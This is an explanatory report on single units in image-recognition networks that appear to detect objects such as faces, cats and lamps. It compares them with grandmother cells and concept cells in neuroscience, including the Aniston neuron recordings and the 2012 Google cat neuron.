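# Object detector neurons in image networks, 2014 to 2020, and the comparison with grandmother cells

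## How an image network is built and what one of its units does

An object detector neuron is a single unit in an image-recognition network that seems to respond to one kind of thing people have a word for, such as a lamp, a wheel or a dog's head. These units develop as the network is trained on labelled photographs, without anyone programming them by hand, and researchers find them by examining what the network's parts respond to. Between 2014 and 2020, several groups reported finding such units, worked out how simpler units combine to make some of them, and argued over whether they should be called object detectors. In that argument, researchers borrowed a term from neuroscience, the grandmother cell, which is a neuron supposed to stand for only one particular person or thing, such as one's grandmother.

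Most of the networks in this report are image classifiers, which take a photograph and output a score for each category on a fixed list. They compute these scores through layers of simple arithmetic, and a unit is one small, repeated piece of that arithmetic.

### Filters and activations

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes a network, now usually called AlexNet, that takes pictures 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a picture is 150,528 numbers.

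The first layer applies filters to the numbers that make up the image. A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. The layer places the filter over a patch of the image of the same size, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, adds up the products, and adds one more fixed number, the bias. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive total unchanged, so f(x) = max(0, x). The result is the unit's activation at that spot.

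A made-up example shows the steps on a greyscale image, where 0 is black and 9 is white. The filter is 3 by 3, with −1 throughout the left column, 0 throughout the middle column and 1 throughout the right column. The bias is −4.

| Patch of the image | Weighted sum | After the bias | Activation after ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge, dark to bright: left and middle columns 1, right column 9 | 27 − 3 = 24 | 20 | 20 |
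| Flat grey: 5 everywhere | 15 − 15 = 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Edge, bright to dark: left column 9, middle and right columns 1 | 3 − 27 = −24 | −28 | 0 |
| Faint edge: left and middle columns 4, right column 5 | 15 − 12 = 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Speck: 0 everywhere except one 9 in the right column | 9 | 5 | 5 |

The positive and negative weights cancel on the flat patch, as they would at any brightness. The bias sets a threshold of 4, and the faint edge gives zero because its sum doesn't exceed it. The bright-to-dark edge also gives zero, so a network that must detect both kinds of edge needs a second filter with the signs of the weights flipped.

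The nine weights look like a vertical-edge filter, and sharp vertical edges do excite the unit most. But a single bright dot in the right place also excites it, a quarter as strongly, as the speck row shows. "Vertical-edge detector" is therefore a fair name for the unit but an incomplete description of it. The same is true, on a much larger scale, of the units called lamp and car detectors.

ReLU also has no upper limit. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose it because it made training faster. In one test, a small network with ReLUs reached a given training error six times faster than the same network with an older function that levels off. ReLU activations run from zero upwards with no marked point at which a unit counts as "on", so anyone who calls a unit a detector has to pick a cut-off.

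### Layers, pooling and the receptive field

The network applies each filter at many positions across the image with the same weights, an operation called convolution. A filter that responds to an edge in the top left corner therefore responds to the same edge in the bottom right. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels across three colour channels, and moves them four pixels at a time. Each filter produces a 55 by 55 grid of activations, called its activation map, which shows where in the image the filter responded and how strongly.

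The neurons in a network can be counted in two ways. Krizhevsky and colleagues count every position on every map as a separate neuron, which gives 650,000. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object detectors emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, count one unit per filter, which gives 96 units in the first layer, then 256, 384, 384 and 256 in the next four convolutional layers. Work on object detectors mostly uses the second method. Here, "unit", "neuron" and "channel" all mean one filter with its whole map. To get a single number for a whole photograph, a researcher can take the largest value on the map.

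Later layers do the same arithmetic on the maps of earlier layers instead of on pixels. A filter in AlexNet's third layer covers 3 by 3 positions on each of 256 maps, so it has 2,304 weights. Activity on an earlier map raises the later unit's total where the weight is positive and lowers it where the weight is negative. Suppose one map marks dark-to-bright edges and another marks bright-to-dark edges. A later unit will respond to a bright vertical bar if its filter has positive weights for the first map on the left and for the second map on the right. The more complex detectors, if they are what they seem, all come from repeating this kind of combination.

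The network shrinks the maps between some layers by pooling. AlexNet keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 block of a map and moves the block two steps at a time, which reduces the first layer's maps from 55 by 55 to 27 by 27. The smaller maps show roughly where something excited the unit, but not exactly where.

Stacking layers also widens a unit's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence its activation at one position. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) give the simple case of stacked 3 by 3 filters, where one layer covers 3 by 3 pixels, two cover 5 by 5, and three cover 7 by 7. Each new layer adds a one-pixel border because it draws on neighbouring positions whose own patches extend one pixel further. After pooling, neighbouring positions are further apart in the image, so the field grows faster.

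The receptive field of a unit in AlexNet's last pooling layer, calculated from the network's design, is 195 pixels on a side, which is most of the picture. The part that mainly affects the unit's activation is much smaller. Zhou and colleagues measured it by covering small patches of photographs one after another and recording how much each unit's activation changed. The typical field at this layer was about 72 pixels on a side in a network trained on scenes and 70 in one trained on objects. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) found more generally that influence follows a bell curve and takes up only a fraction of the theoretical field. The units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer therefore depend mainly on a region about a third as wide as the picture, which is enough for a lamp or a face but often too little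 for a whole room.

After the convolutional layers, AlexNet has three fully connected layers. Each unit in them takes input from the entire previous layer and produces one activation per picture instead of a map. The first two layers have 4,096 units each. The last has 1,000, one per category, and a final step called softmax converts their totals into probabilities that add up to one.

### The networks and the photographs

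AlexNet and VGG-16 are two of the three designs that come up repeatedly. Versions of AlexNet, the oldest of the three, won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The correct label was missing from their five best guesses on 15.3 per cent of test pictures, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. VGG-16, by Simonyan and Zisserman, has sixteen layers with weights and uses 3 by 3 filters in all its convolutional layers.

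The third is InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues entered in the 2014 competition and described in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It has 22 layers with weights, most of them in nine modules that run filters of several sizes side by side and stack the resulting maps. Three of these modules, named 3b, 4c and 4e, have 480, 512 and 832 units.

The photographs come from two collections. ImageNet sorts pictures mainly by the object they show. It appeared in 2009 with over three million labelled images, when the usual collections held tens of thousands, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). The competition used a part of it with 1,000 categories and, from 2012 on, 1,281,167 training pictures (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The categories include 120 breeds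 of dog, so features that help with dogs are very useful to a network. Each picture has exactly one label, whatever else is in it. A photograph labelled as a breed of dog may also show a sofa and a lamp, and a unit that responds to the lamp will look mistaken to anyone who checks it only against the label.

The Places dataset sorts pictures by the kind of place they show, such as a bedroom or a street. In 2014 Zhou and colleagues compared two networks of AlexNet's design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on 2.4 million Places pictures in 205 categories, so the networks differed mainly in their training pictures and labels. *Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) describes the enlarged collection of more than ten million pictures and a standard selection from it, Places365, which was used to train AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. No Places label marks a lamp or a bed, so if a network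 trained on Places has a lamp detector, it arose as a by-product of learning to tell places apart.

### Training, and why hidden units come without names

People choose the number of layers and the number and sizes of the filters, but training sets the weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues started AlexNet's weights as small random numbers, which make the network's output useless. The training procedure takes a picture with a known label, measures how little probability the network gave to the right category, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. AlexNet has 60 million weights and biases, and training it on two graphics cards took five to six days, going through 1.2 million pictures about ninety times in batches of 128.

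The method for working out the adjustments is back-propagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, made famous. Write E for the error and w for one weight. The procedure computes ∂E/∂w, the rate at which the error grows as that weight increases, and then changes the weight by

Δw = −ε · ∂E/∂w

where ε is a small step size. For weights that lead into the output layer the calculation is easy, because the desired output is known. For a unit i further back, with output yᵢ, the procedure adds up its effects on all the units j that it feeds:

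∂E/∂yᵢ = Σⱼ (∂E/∂xⱼ) · wⱼᵢ

Here xⱼ is the total input to unit j, and wⱼᵢ is the weight from i to j. The calculation moves backwards from the output, one layer at a time, and uses no target value for unit i. Training adjusts the unit only according to whether more or less activation from it would have helped the layers above get the label right.

The units between input and output are called hidden units, which Rumelhart and colleagues define as units "whose actual or desired states are not specified by the task". The task does specify the desired states of output units. AlexNet's four-hundredth output unit, for example, is trained to stand for whatever category the organisers put four-hundredth on their list. A hidden unit's number has no such meaning. Krizhevsky and colleagues note that the order of the maps within a layer is arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect a second training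 run from other random weights to produce the same feature at the same number.

Hidden units can still come to represent something. In the 1986 paper, Rumelhart and colleagues drew up two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all, and trained a network to complete facts such as "Colin has-aunt ...". Each person had their own input unit, and these fed a group of six hidden units. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, the first of the six mainly separated the English from the Italians, the second encoded a person's generation, and the sixth encoded the branch of the family. The input did not explicitly encode any of these properties. The network also correctly completed the four facts left out of training. Colin himself was represented by a pattern of activity over all six units, not by any one of them. People can therefore find nameable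 properties in single units even when the things that have those properties are represented across several, so both sides of the later dispute could cite this network as support.

Rumelhart and colleagues could discover this by looking at the weights, since each of the six units had only 24 weights from the people, and each weight came from a named person. In an image network, this works for the first layer, where the weights apply directly to pixels and a filter can be printed as a tiny picture. AlexNet's first-layer filters turned out to be edges, stripes and coloured blobs, which nearly everyone accepts as meaningful. The method stops working soon after that, because the weights in later layers apply to maps that have no names. A third-layer unit has 2,304 such weights.

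One way to investigate whether a unit deep in the network stands for anything is to collect the pictures that excite it most and see what they have in common. This test can miss weaker responses. The edge filter in the table would pass it, because its strongest responses all come from sharp edges, and its responses to specks would go unnoticed. Similarly, if the pictures that most excite a unit all contain lamps, other things may still excite it more weakly, and some lamps may not excite it at all. Only a unit that responded to every lamp and to nothing else would resemble the neuron that stands for one's grandmother, and even then the network might not use it.

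Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found that some researchers reported grandmother cells in artificial networks, others reported object detectors that fall short of grandmother cells, and others held that networks spread what they learn over many units. Gale and colleagues suspected that part of the disagreement came from comparing different networks, trained on different tasks, with measures that were not comparable.

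## Grandmother cells in neuroscience and the Jennifer Aniston neuron

Neuroscientists disagreed about what a grandmother cell was long before anyone looked for one in an image network. Charles Gross, who helped discover brain cells that respond to faces, traced the history of the term in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (2002). He contrasted the grandmother cell with the opposite extreme, ensemble coding, in which one cell responds to wrinkles, another to white hair, and only the pattern across the whole group identifies a particular grandmother.

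### Where the idea came from

The idea of the grandmother cell grew out of research on how the brain detects edges. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Cells they named "simple" responded to a bar or edge at one angle in one place, while "complex" cells responded to the same angle but tolerated a shift in position. They proposed that each complex cell tolerates this shift because it pools the output of several simple cells. Cells at later stages responded to more specific patterns and depended less on where the pattern appeared. In 1965, Hubel and Wiesel wrote that how far such analysis could go was "anyone's guess".

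In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that the chain of processing in the brain ends in single cells for whole perceptions, such as a face, a hand or an emotional expression. He called these cells gnostic units. He also proposed that cells for the same kind of thing sit together in one area of the cortex, so that damage to that area would take away the ability to recognise that kind of thing. There was some evidence for the effect of damage. Some patients could no longer recognise faces after damage to the temporal lobe, and monkeys did badly at telling objects apart after losing the inferior temporal cortex, a region low on the side of the brain. But nobody had yet recorded from a gnostic unit.

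The name "grandmother cell" came from Jerome Lettvin, who didn't know of Konorski's proposal. Around 1969, he told students in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about an imaginary neurosurgeon who finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, whether in person, in a photograph or in a caricature. The surgeon destroys all of these cells in the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy then remembers a red dress that walked around the house, but not who wore it, and the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells.

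Horace Barlow's 1972 paper *Single units and sensation* criticised the idea of grandmother cells and proposed a similar one. Barlow thought that one cell couldn't represent every aspect of what a person sees, and that a small number of cells would do so together. He called these "cardinal" cells, after the single "pontifical" cell to which William James had imagined in 1890 that consciousness attaches, because cardinals rank below the pope and there are more of them.

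By then Gross and colleagues had found cells in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that fired selectively to hands and to faces. Konorski took these cells as confirmation. Gross was more doubtful, because even the most selective face cells fire more weakly to a variety of other faces, and different cells respond to different aspects of a face. Representing a particular face therefore probably depends on a group of cells. There was little good evidence of cells for fruit or tree branches, although monkeys trained on arbitrary objects do develop cells that are very specific to them. Gross's explanation is that a monkey must tell very similar faces apart but has no need to tell one banana from another.

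Someone who speaks of a grandmother cell may be claiming that the cell responds to one thing and nothing else, that no other cell serves that thing, or that an observer could tell from this cell's output alone whether the thing was there. The second claim is the easiest to ridicule, but neither Lettvin nor Gross made it. Lettvin's surgeon had to destroy 18,000 cells, and Gross allows for many grandmother cells per grandmother, so that losing one or two might make no difference. The third claim doesn't require the first, because an observer could ignore the weak firing of a cell that fires strongly for one person and weakly for a few others.

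### The recordings of 2005

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) revived the argument about grandmother cells with recordings from eight epilepsy patients, aged 17 to 47, whose seizures drugs had failed to control. Surgeons had put electrodes into their brains for seven to ten days to find where the seizures began, and chose the locations for that purpose alone. Fine wires at the electrode tips picked up the firing of nearby cells in the hippocampus, amygdala, entorhinal cortex and parahippocampal gyrus. All four are in the medial temporal lobe, which is important for forming memories and receives input from the higher visual areas.

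The experiment began with a screening session, usually in the early morning, in which a patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some that the researchers chose after interviewing the patient. The researchers quickly checked which pictures had excited any cell. In a later testing session, they showed three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things, varying the clothes, size and point of view. An average testing session had 89 pictures and covered 14 individuals or objects. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, while the patient pressed a key to indicate whether it showed a face.

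The researchers recorded 993 signals, or "units", from the wires. Of these, 343 were single neurons and 650 were multi-units, the mixed firing of several neurons that they could not separate. A unit counted as responding to a picture if its median number of spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons fire) was at least two and was more than five standard deviations above its usual level. By this rule, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and these responded on average to 2.8 per cent of the pictures.

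The researchers then tested whether a unit that responded to one picture of a person also responded to the others. Their measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random picture of the person draws more spikes than a random picture of anything else, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means the unit always fired more for the person. They called a unit invariant if its score exceeded the scores for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. Fifty-one units met this criterion, 38 of them for particular people, six for landmarks, five for animals and two for foods. Their median score was 0.94, and 30 of the 51 were single neurons.

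| Unit | Responded to | Did not respond to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jennifer Aniston (single neuron, left posterior hippocampus) | All seven photographs of Aniston alone | Aniston together with Brad Pitt; other faces, landmarks, animals and objects, or only very weakly |
| Halle Berry (single neuron, right anterior hippocampus) | Photographs, a drawing, Berry dressed as Catwoman, the written name | Other drawings; pictures of Catwoman that did not show Berry |
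| Sydney Opera House (multi-unit, left anterior hippocampus) | The Opera House, the Baha'i Temple, the words "Sydney Opera" | The words "Eiffel Tower" |

The Aniston neuron was nearly silent when it was not responding to pictures of her. It fired an average of 0.02 spikes in the 700 milliseconds before a picture appeared, and 4.85 spikes in a 300-millisecond window after a picture of Aniston. Its score on 87 pictures was 1.00. In an experiment the next day, however, the same neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*.

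The patient with the Opera House unit had identified both buildings as the Opera House, so the researchers counted them as one landmark. This does not establish that the unit followed what the patient believed, because buildings that a patient confuses presumably look alike, and a multi-unit could combine one neuron for each building. Responses to written names are harder to explain by visual similarity, since "Halle Berry" in letters shares no visual features with a photograph of Berry. Only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to both a person or thing and its name.

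### How many cells for each thing, and how many things for each cell

Neurons like these are now usually called concept cells. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not think that each cell coded for only one thing. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different people or things, and sessions of about half an hour could cover only a tiny share of what a patient might recognise. They also found it suspiciously easy to find a picture that excited a given cell. Quian Quiroga, Kreiman, Koch and Fried stated the conclusion in the title of a 2008 paper, *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*.

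A sparse code falls between a localist code and a distributed one. Suppose there are ten cells, each either on or off. A localist code gives each thing its own cell, so ten cells can represent ten things. A distributed code uses the pattern over all ten cells, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, most with about half the cells on. A sparse code with exactly two cells on at a time has 45 patterns, and each cell is on in nine of them. Real brains may also have many copies of each cell, which protects against damage but adds no new patterns.

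Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated where the human cells fall on this scale. They defined the sparseness a as the fraction of all the things a person knows that one neuron responds to. If a person knows U things, a strict grandmother cell has a = 1/U, and a fully distributed code has a = 1/2. A neuron that sees S pictures will then respond to s of them with probability

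P(s) = C(S, s) · aˢ · (1 − a)^(S − s)

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures out of S. Waydo and colleagues began with every value of a equally likely and used Bayes' rule to work backwards from the responses to the probable values of a. They extended the formula to cover many neurons in one session and applied it to 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. The mean estimate was 0.54 per cent with the strict definition of a response and 1.2 per cent with a looser one. They concluded that a most likely lies between 0.2 and 1 per cent.

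A rough calculation shows why strict grandmother cells fit the data badly. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. If a patient knows 10,000 things and each cell responds to only one of them, the chance that a cell responds to any of the 88 pictures is about 0.9 per cent. The researchers should then have found one responsive unit in every two or three sessions, but they found 7.9 per session, about twenty times as many. If each cell instead responds to 0.54 per cent of things (a = 0.54 per cent), the same calculation predicts 15.9 per session, about twice the number found. Waydo and colleagues considered their model a very good fit to the data, but the gap may mean that the cells differ a lot in how selective they are, or that some of them don't represent things at all.

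The medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, so a sparseness of 0.54 per cent means that around five million of them respond to a typical thing. An adult recognises perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object, so each neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 of them. On these numbers, the Aniston neuron also responded to dozens of things that the patient was never shown. In an article for general readers with the misleading headline *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch argued that if researchers who sample so few cells find one that fires to Aniston, there must be many more.

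These figures depend on assumptions. Waydo and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit because the patients saw familiar faces and places, which may excite more cells than unfamiliar ones do, and because electrodes miss the many neurons that stay silent throughout a session. They also allow that the neurons might signal that something is familiar or recent, in which case a neuron might respond to only one or a few of perhaps hundreds of things the memory system is tracking. Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, argued that grandmother cells could be an efficient way to store information, provided that other cells encode the input in a distributed way.

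### What the cells respond to when the setting changes

Later recordings tested how far a neuron's response persists when the same person or thing is presented in different ways. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, describes several such recordings from other laboratories. One hippocampal neuron responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey, to her written name and to her name spoken by a synthetic voice. It also responded, less strongly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. In another experiment, patients watched two superimposed pictures and tried to strengthen one by thinking about it, while the firing of four of their own neurons controlled the display. They succeeded in 596 of 864 trials, so thinking about a person can make such a neuron fire even when a competing picture is on the screen.

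According to the review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, researchers could work out from the firing of these neurons which person a patient was looking at, but generally not which photograph of that person. Rey, Gori and colleagues, in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, suggest that this lack of detail suits a memory system, with the sensory details of a memory held in the neocortex. The Aniston neuron did not fire when Brad Pitt was in the picture with her, so its invariance across pictures was not complete.

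Information about broader categories seems to be spread over more cells. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients who looked at 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories. A classifier trained on the firing of the whole population also recognised the category of pictures it had not been trained on. In *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025), a study of 721 neurons during a memory task with five categories, many neurons in each group helped encode the category, but each did so only in brief intervals.

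*Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* (2025) found sparse coding only for items that had raised the cells' firing when they first appeared and that patients later remembered. This suggests that a sparse response may depend on whether the brain stored the item, as well as on what the item is. Neither of the 2025 studies tracked the same concept cell across settings, so they provide only indirect evidence on that question.

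### Bowers's defence and the replies

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended the unpopular idea of grandmother cells in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*. In his definition, which Roy quotes, a localist neuron codes for one familiar thing, doesn't directly contribute to representing anything else, and has an output that can be interpreted on its own. Bowers thus kept the claims that cells are selective and can be interpreted individually, but gave up the claim that each thing has only one cell. He also didn't propose single cells for events, such as a grandmother crying, or for whole sentences.

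Bowers defends grandmother cells by distinguishing what a neuron responds to from what it represents. In a 1981 model of reading, each word has one unit. The input "blur" strongly excites the unit for "blur" and partly excites the unit for "blue", which still represents only "blue". If brains work like this, the weak responses of face cells to other faces aren't evidence against grandmother cells, because recognition happens only when a cell's firing passes a threshold.

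James McClelland, one of that model's designers, was also one of the critics. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied that a code is localist or distributed only relative to a list of things. The model's letter units are localist for letters but distributed for words, since each word excites several units and each unit serves many words. Plaut and McClelland also objected that recordings of firing can't show which kind of code a network uses, because in both kinds several cells fire for each thing and each cell fires at least a little for several things. A network's knowledge lies in its connections. Deleting the unit for "time" leaves the model unable to recognize "time" as a word, and recordings of which cells fire don't test for that kind of dependence.

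Bowers had also suggested that the 50 to 150 things a neuron responds to might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland answered that a neuron that responds to only one of U things has a sparseness of 1/U. Even the lowest estimate of sparseness, 0.2 per cent, would then mean that a patient could represent only 500 things, which is far too few. This seems right, and it is the strongest numerical argument against reading the hippocampal neurons as strict grandmother cells.

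They also asked what counts as "one thing", using the example of a slice of toast that Bowers might have eaten one morning. Bowers had never seen that slice before, so recognising it must have depended on experience with other slices. A single unit for toast in general would miss distinctions that sometimes matter, such as the kind of bread. If each remembered slice had its own unit, recognising a new slice would draw on many units, and the code would no longer be localist.

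Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, were less hostile. They praised Bowers for bringing psychological models and recordings together, but preferred measuring how sparse a code is on a continuous scale to sorting codes into types.

Bowers answered that the theory concerns only familiar things that a person can identify. The theory requires McClelland to have a cell for one particular tulip only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise he needs only a cell for tulips in general, and cells lower in the hierarchy encode how the individual flower looks. Bowers made the same complaint in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* about a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao, who found that about 200 monkey neurons together encode a face along 50 dimensions and concluded that single cells don't code for individual faces. The monkeys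 had seen unfamiliar human faces, and no theory predicts a dedicated cell for an unfamiliar face. Bowers, Martin and Gale extended the objection to other critics in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*.

Restricting the theory to familiar things answers the worry that a brain has too few cells, and Bowers is right about the monkeys. But the restriction makes the theory hard to test, since a researcher would have to show that a cell codes for none of the thousands of other things the person knows. It also leaves open how broad a "thing" can be. Under the same post, a reader signing as Max objected that a grandmother is an individual, not a category, so a cell for any category, however narrow, is not a grandmother cell. Roy counts category cells as grandmother cells. A unit in an image network that responds to every lamp and nothing else could therefore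 qualify under Bowers's or Roy's definition, but not under Max's. Bowers's laboratory went on to study artificial networks, and *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* describes some of them as learning highly selective units.

### Whether such a cell does anything

A cell could be perfectly selective and still play no part in recognition. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, compare such a cell to a light on a food machine that changes colour with each dish but has no effect on which dish is served. Their main evidence comes from 219 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, which Vogels recorded while monkeys sorted pictures into trees and non-trees. A computer classifier used the neurons' firing to identify the category of the picture correctly 83 per cent of the time. Removing the 57 neurons that responded to only one category left its accuracy about the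 same. Removing 49 broadly tuned neurons, which responded to both categories but preferred one, made it much less accurate.

This experiment shows what a classifier can extract from the recordings, which may differ from what the monkey's brain uses. The selective neurons were also far from ideal category cells, because none responded to every picture in its preferred category.

Thomas and French add that they know of no patient who lost the ability to recognise one familiar person or thing and kept everything else. A review of 79 patients with selective losses found that they lost whole categories, such as animals or fruit and vegetables. But if millions of cells represent each person, and the same cells also represent many other people and things, an injury would hardly ever remove the ability to recognise only one person. The lack of such patients is therefore evidence against a small cluster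 of cells for each person, but much weaker evidence against sparse codes. Concept cells may also serve memory more than recognition. Quian Quiroga and colleagues noted in 2005 that patients who have lost the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally.

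## The face and cat neurons of 2012 and the grandmother-cell test of 2014

The grandmother cell entered work on image networks as the inspiration for a large experiment at Google. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, presented at a conference in Edinburgh in June 2012, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) started from the conjecture that the human brain has "grandmother neurons", meaning neurons highly specific to one class of thing. They cited the cells for faces and hands and the 2005 recordings from epilepsy patients. They asked whether a network could develop such a neuron from unlabelled pictures. If it could, they reasoned, a baby might in principle learn to group faces by seeing many of them, without guidance or reward.

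### A network trained on video frames

AlexNet and the other classifiers learn from labels. Le and colleagues used an autoencoder instead, which is a network that learns by rebuilding its own input. Each stage of their network converts its input x into activations with one set of weights, W₁, and tries to recover x from those activations with another set, W₂. Training adjusts both sets to make this quantity small, summed over the training pictures:

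‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

The first part measures how far the rebuilt input is from the original. The second part penalises activity. Hⱼ adds up the squared activations of the neighbouring filters that feed pooling unit j, ε is a small constant, and λ, which Le and colleagues set to 0.1, controls the size of the penalty. Training therefore favours rebuilding each picture with few groups of filters, and filters that tend to respond together end up in the same group. No term depends on faces, cats or any other category.

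The full network has nine layers, arranged in three such stages. Each stage has a filtering layer, a pooling layer and a layer that rescales every activation relative to its neighbours. Unlike AlexNet, the network does not reuse a filter's weights across the image, so each filter applies to one fixed region, and the network has a billion weights. The training images were 200-by-200-pixel frames, one from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

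To look for a face neuron, Le and colleagues put together 37,000 test pictures, of which 13,026 were faces and the rest were random objects from ImageNet. For every neuron they found the lowest and highest activation, tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between them, and kept the one that best separated faces from other pictures. They did the same for cat faces and human bodies. The best neuron for each compares with simpler methods as follows, with accuracy in per cent.

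| Method | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answering "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Best neuron before training | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Best of 100,000 patches from training pictures, used as templates | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Best neuron after training | 81.7 | 76.8 | 74.6 |

Always answering "no" scores 64.8 per cent because that is the share of test pictures without the object. Choosing the best neuron on the same pictures used to score it inflates its score, but probably not by much. Le and colleagues chose the best neuron in the untrained network in the same way, and it scored only two points above 64.8 per cent.

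The face neuron depended on the network having seen faces. When Le and colleagues removed every training picture in which a face-detection program found a face and retrained the network, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent, no better than a good template. The original neuron kept responding when they shifted and resized ten face pictures, and when they used pictures of heads turned to different angles.

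Still, 81.7 per cent is a modest score for a detector. If the neuron were equally accurate on faces and other pictures, it would detect about 82 per cent of faces and wrongly respond to about 18 per cent of other pictures. In a collection where 3 per cent of pictures showed a face, only about one in eight of the neuron's responses would be correct. This problem is less apparent in the test because a third of its pictures were faces.

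Le and colleagues tested only one of the three claims that people make with the term "grandmother cell", that a single cell's output can show whether an object is present. The face neuron's output identified faces better than chance but was often wrong. Le and colleagues did not test whether the neuron responds only to faces, or whether it is the only neuron for faces. A neuron for faces in general would also fail the stricter definition, which requires the cell to respond to one individual rather than a category.

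Google and the press gave more attention to the cat neuron. *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* (Dean and Ng, 2012), by two members of the team, compared the network to a "newborn brain" that watches YouTube for a week, and reported that one of its neurons had learned to respond strongly to cats. *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (Markoff, 2012), in The New York Times, described the "grandmother neuron" as a cell that recognises one individual's face. The cat neuron was the least accurate of the three neurons. Dean told Markoff that the network probably had other neurons for side views of cats, which would mean this one represented cats seen from the front. Ng called it a "loose and frankly awful analogy" to match the network's parameters with synapses.

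### A stricter test

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, gave the cat neuron as an example of the interest in finding grandmother cells in networks. They objected that the usual evidence for such cells, the few images that excite a filter most, doesn't show how the filter responds to all other images. They therefore defined a grandmother-cell filter for cats as one that fires strongly on all cats and on nothing else, so it needs both high precision and high recall.

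Their measure, average precision, combines the two. It ranks all the pictures by how strongly they excite the filter, goes down the list, and averages the precision reached at each level of recall. In a made-up set of 1,000 pictures, 100 of them cats, a perfect cat filter ranks all the cats first and scores 1, while a filter that responds to cats no more than to other pictures scores about 0.1. A filter whose ten strongest pictures are all cats, with the other 90 cats scattered evenly through the rest of the list, scores only about 0.22, although its top ten pictures would make it look like a cat detector.

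Agrawal and colleagues applied this measure to the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, trained on ImageNet. Their test pictures came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection with 20 kinds of object in which people had drawn a box around each object. They ran the contents of each box through the network and took each filter's largest activation as its response. For each kind of object, they ranked the filters by average precision and looked at the best five.

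In the 2014 test, filters resembled grandmother cells for only a few kinds of object, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most of the others, even the best filters lost precision quickly as recall rose. The test covered only the 20 kinds of object in PASCAL, so a filter could do well on cats and still fire for rabbits.

Agrawal and colleagues also asked how many filters it takes to recognise each kind of object. They trained a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the 256 filter responses, and ranked the filters by the size of their weights. Then they trained new classifiers on only the top filter, the top two, the top three, the top five and so on, and recorded how many filters were needed to reach 50 and 90 per cent of the average precision with all 256. These are some of the counts for the network trained only on ImageNet.

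| Object | Filters needed for 50% of full performance | Filters needed for 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Train | 10 | 45 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

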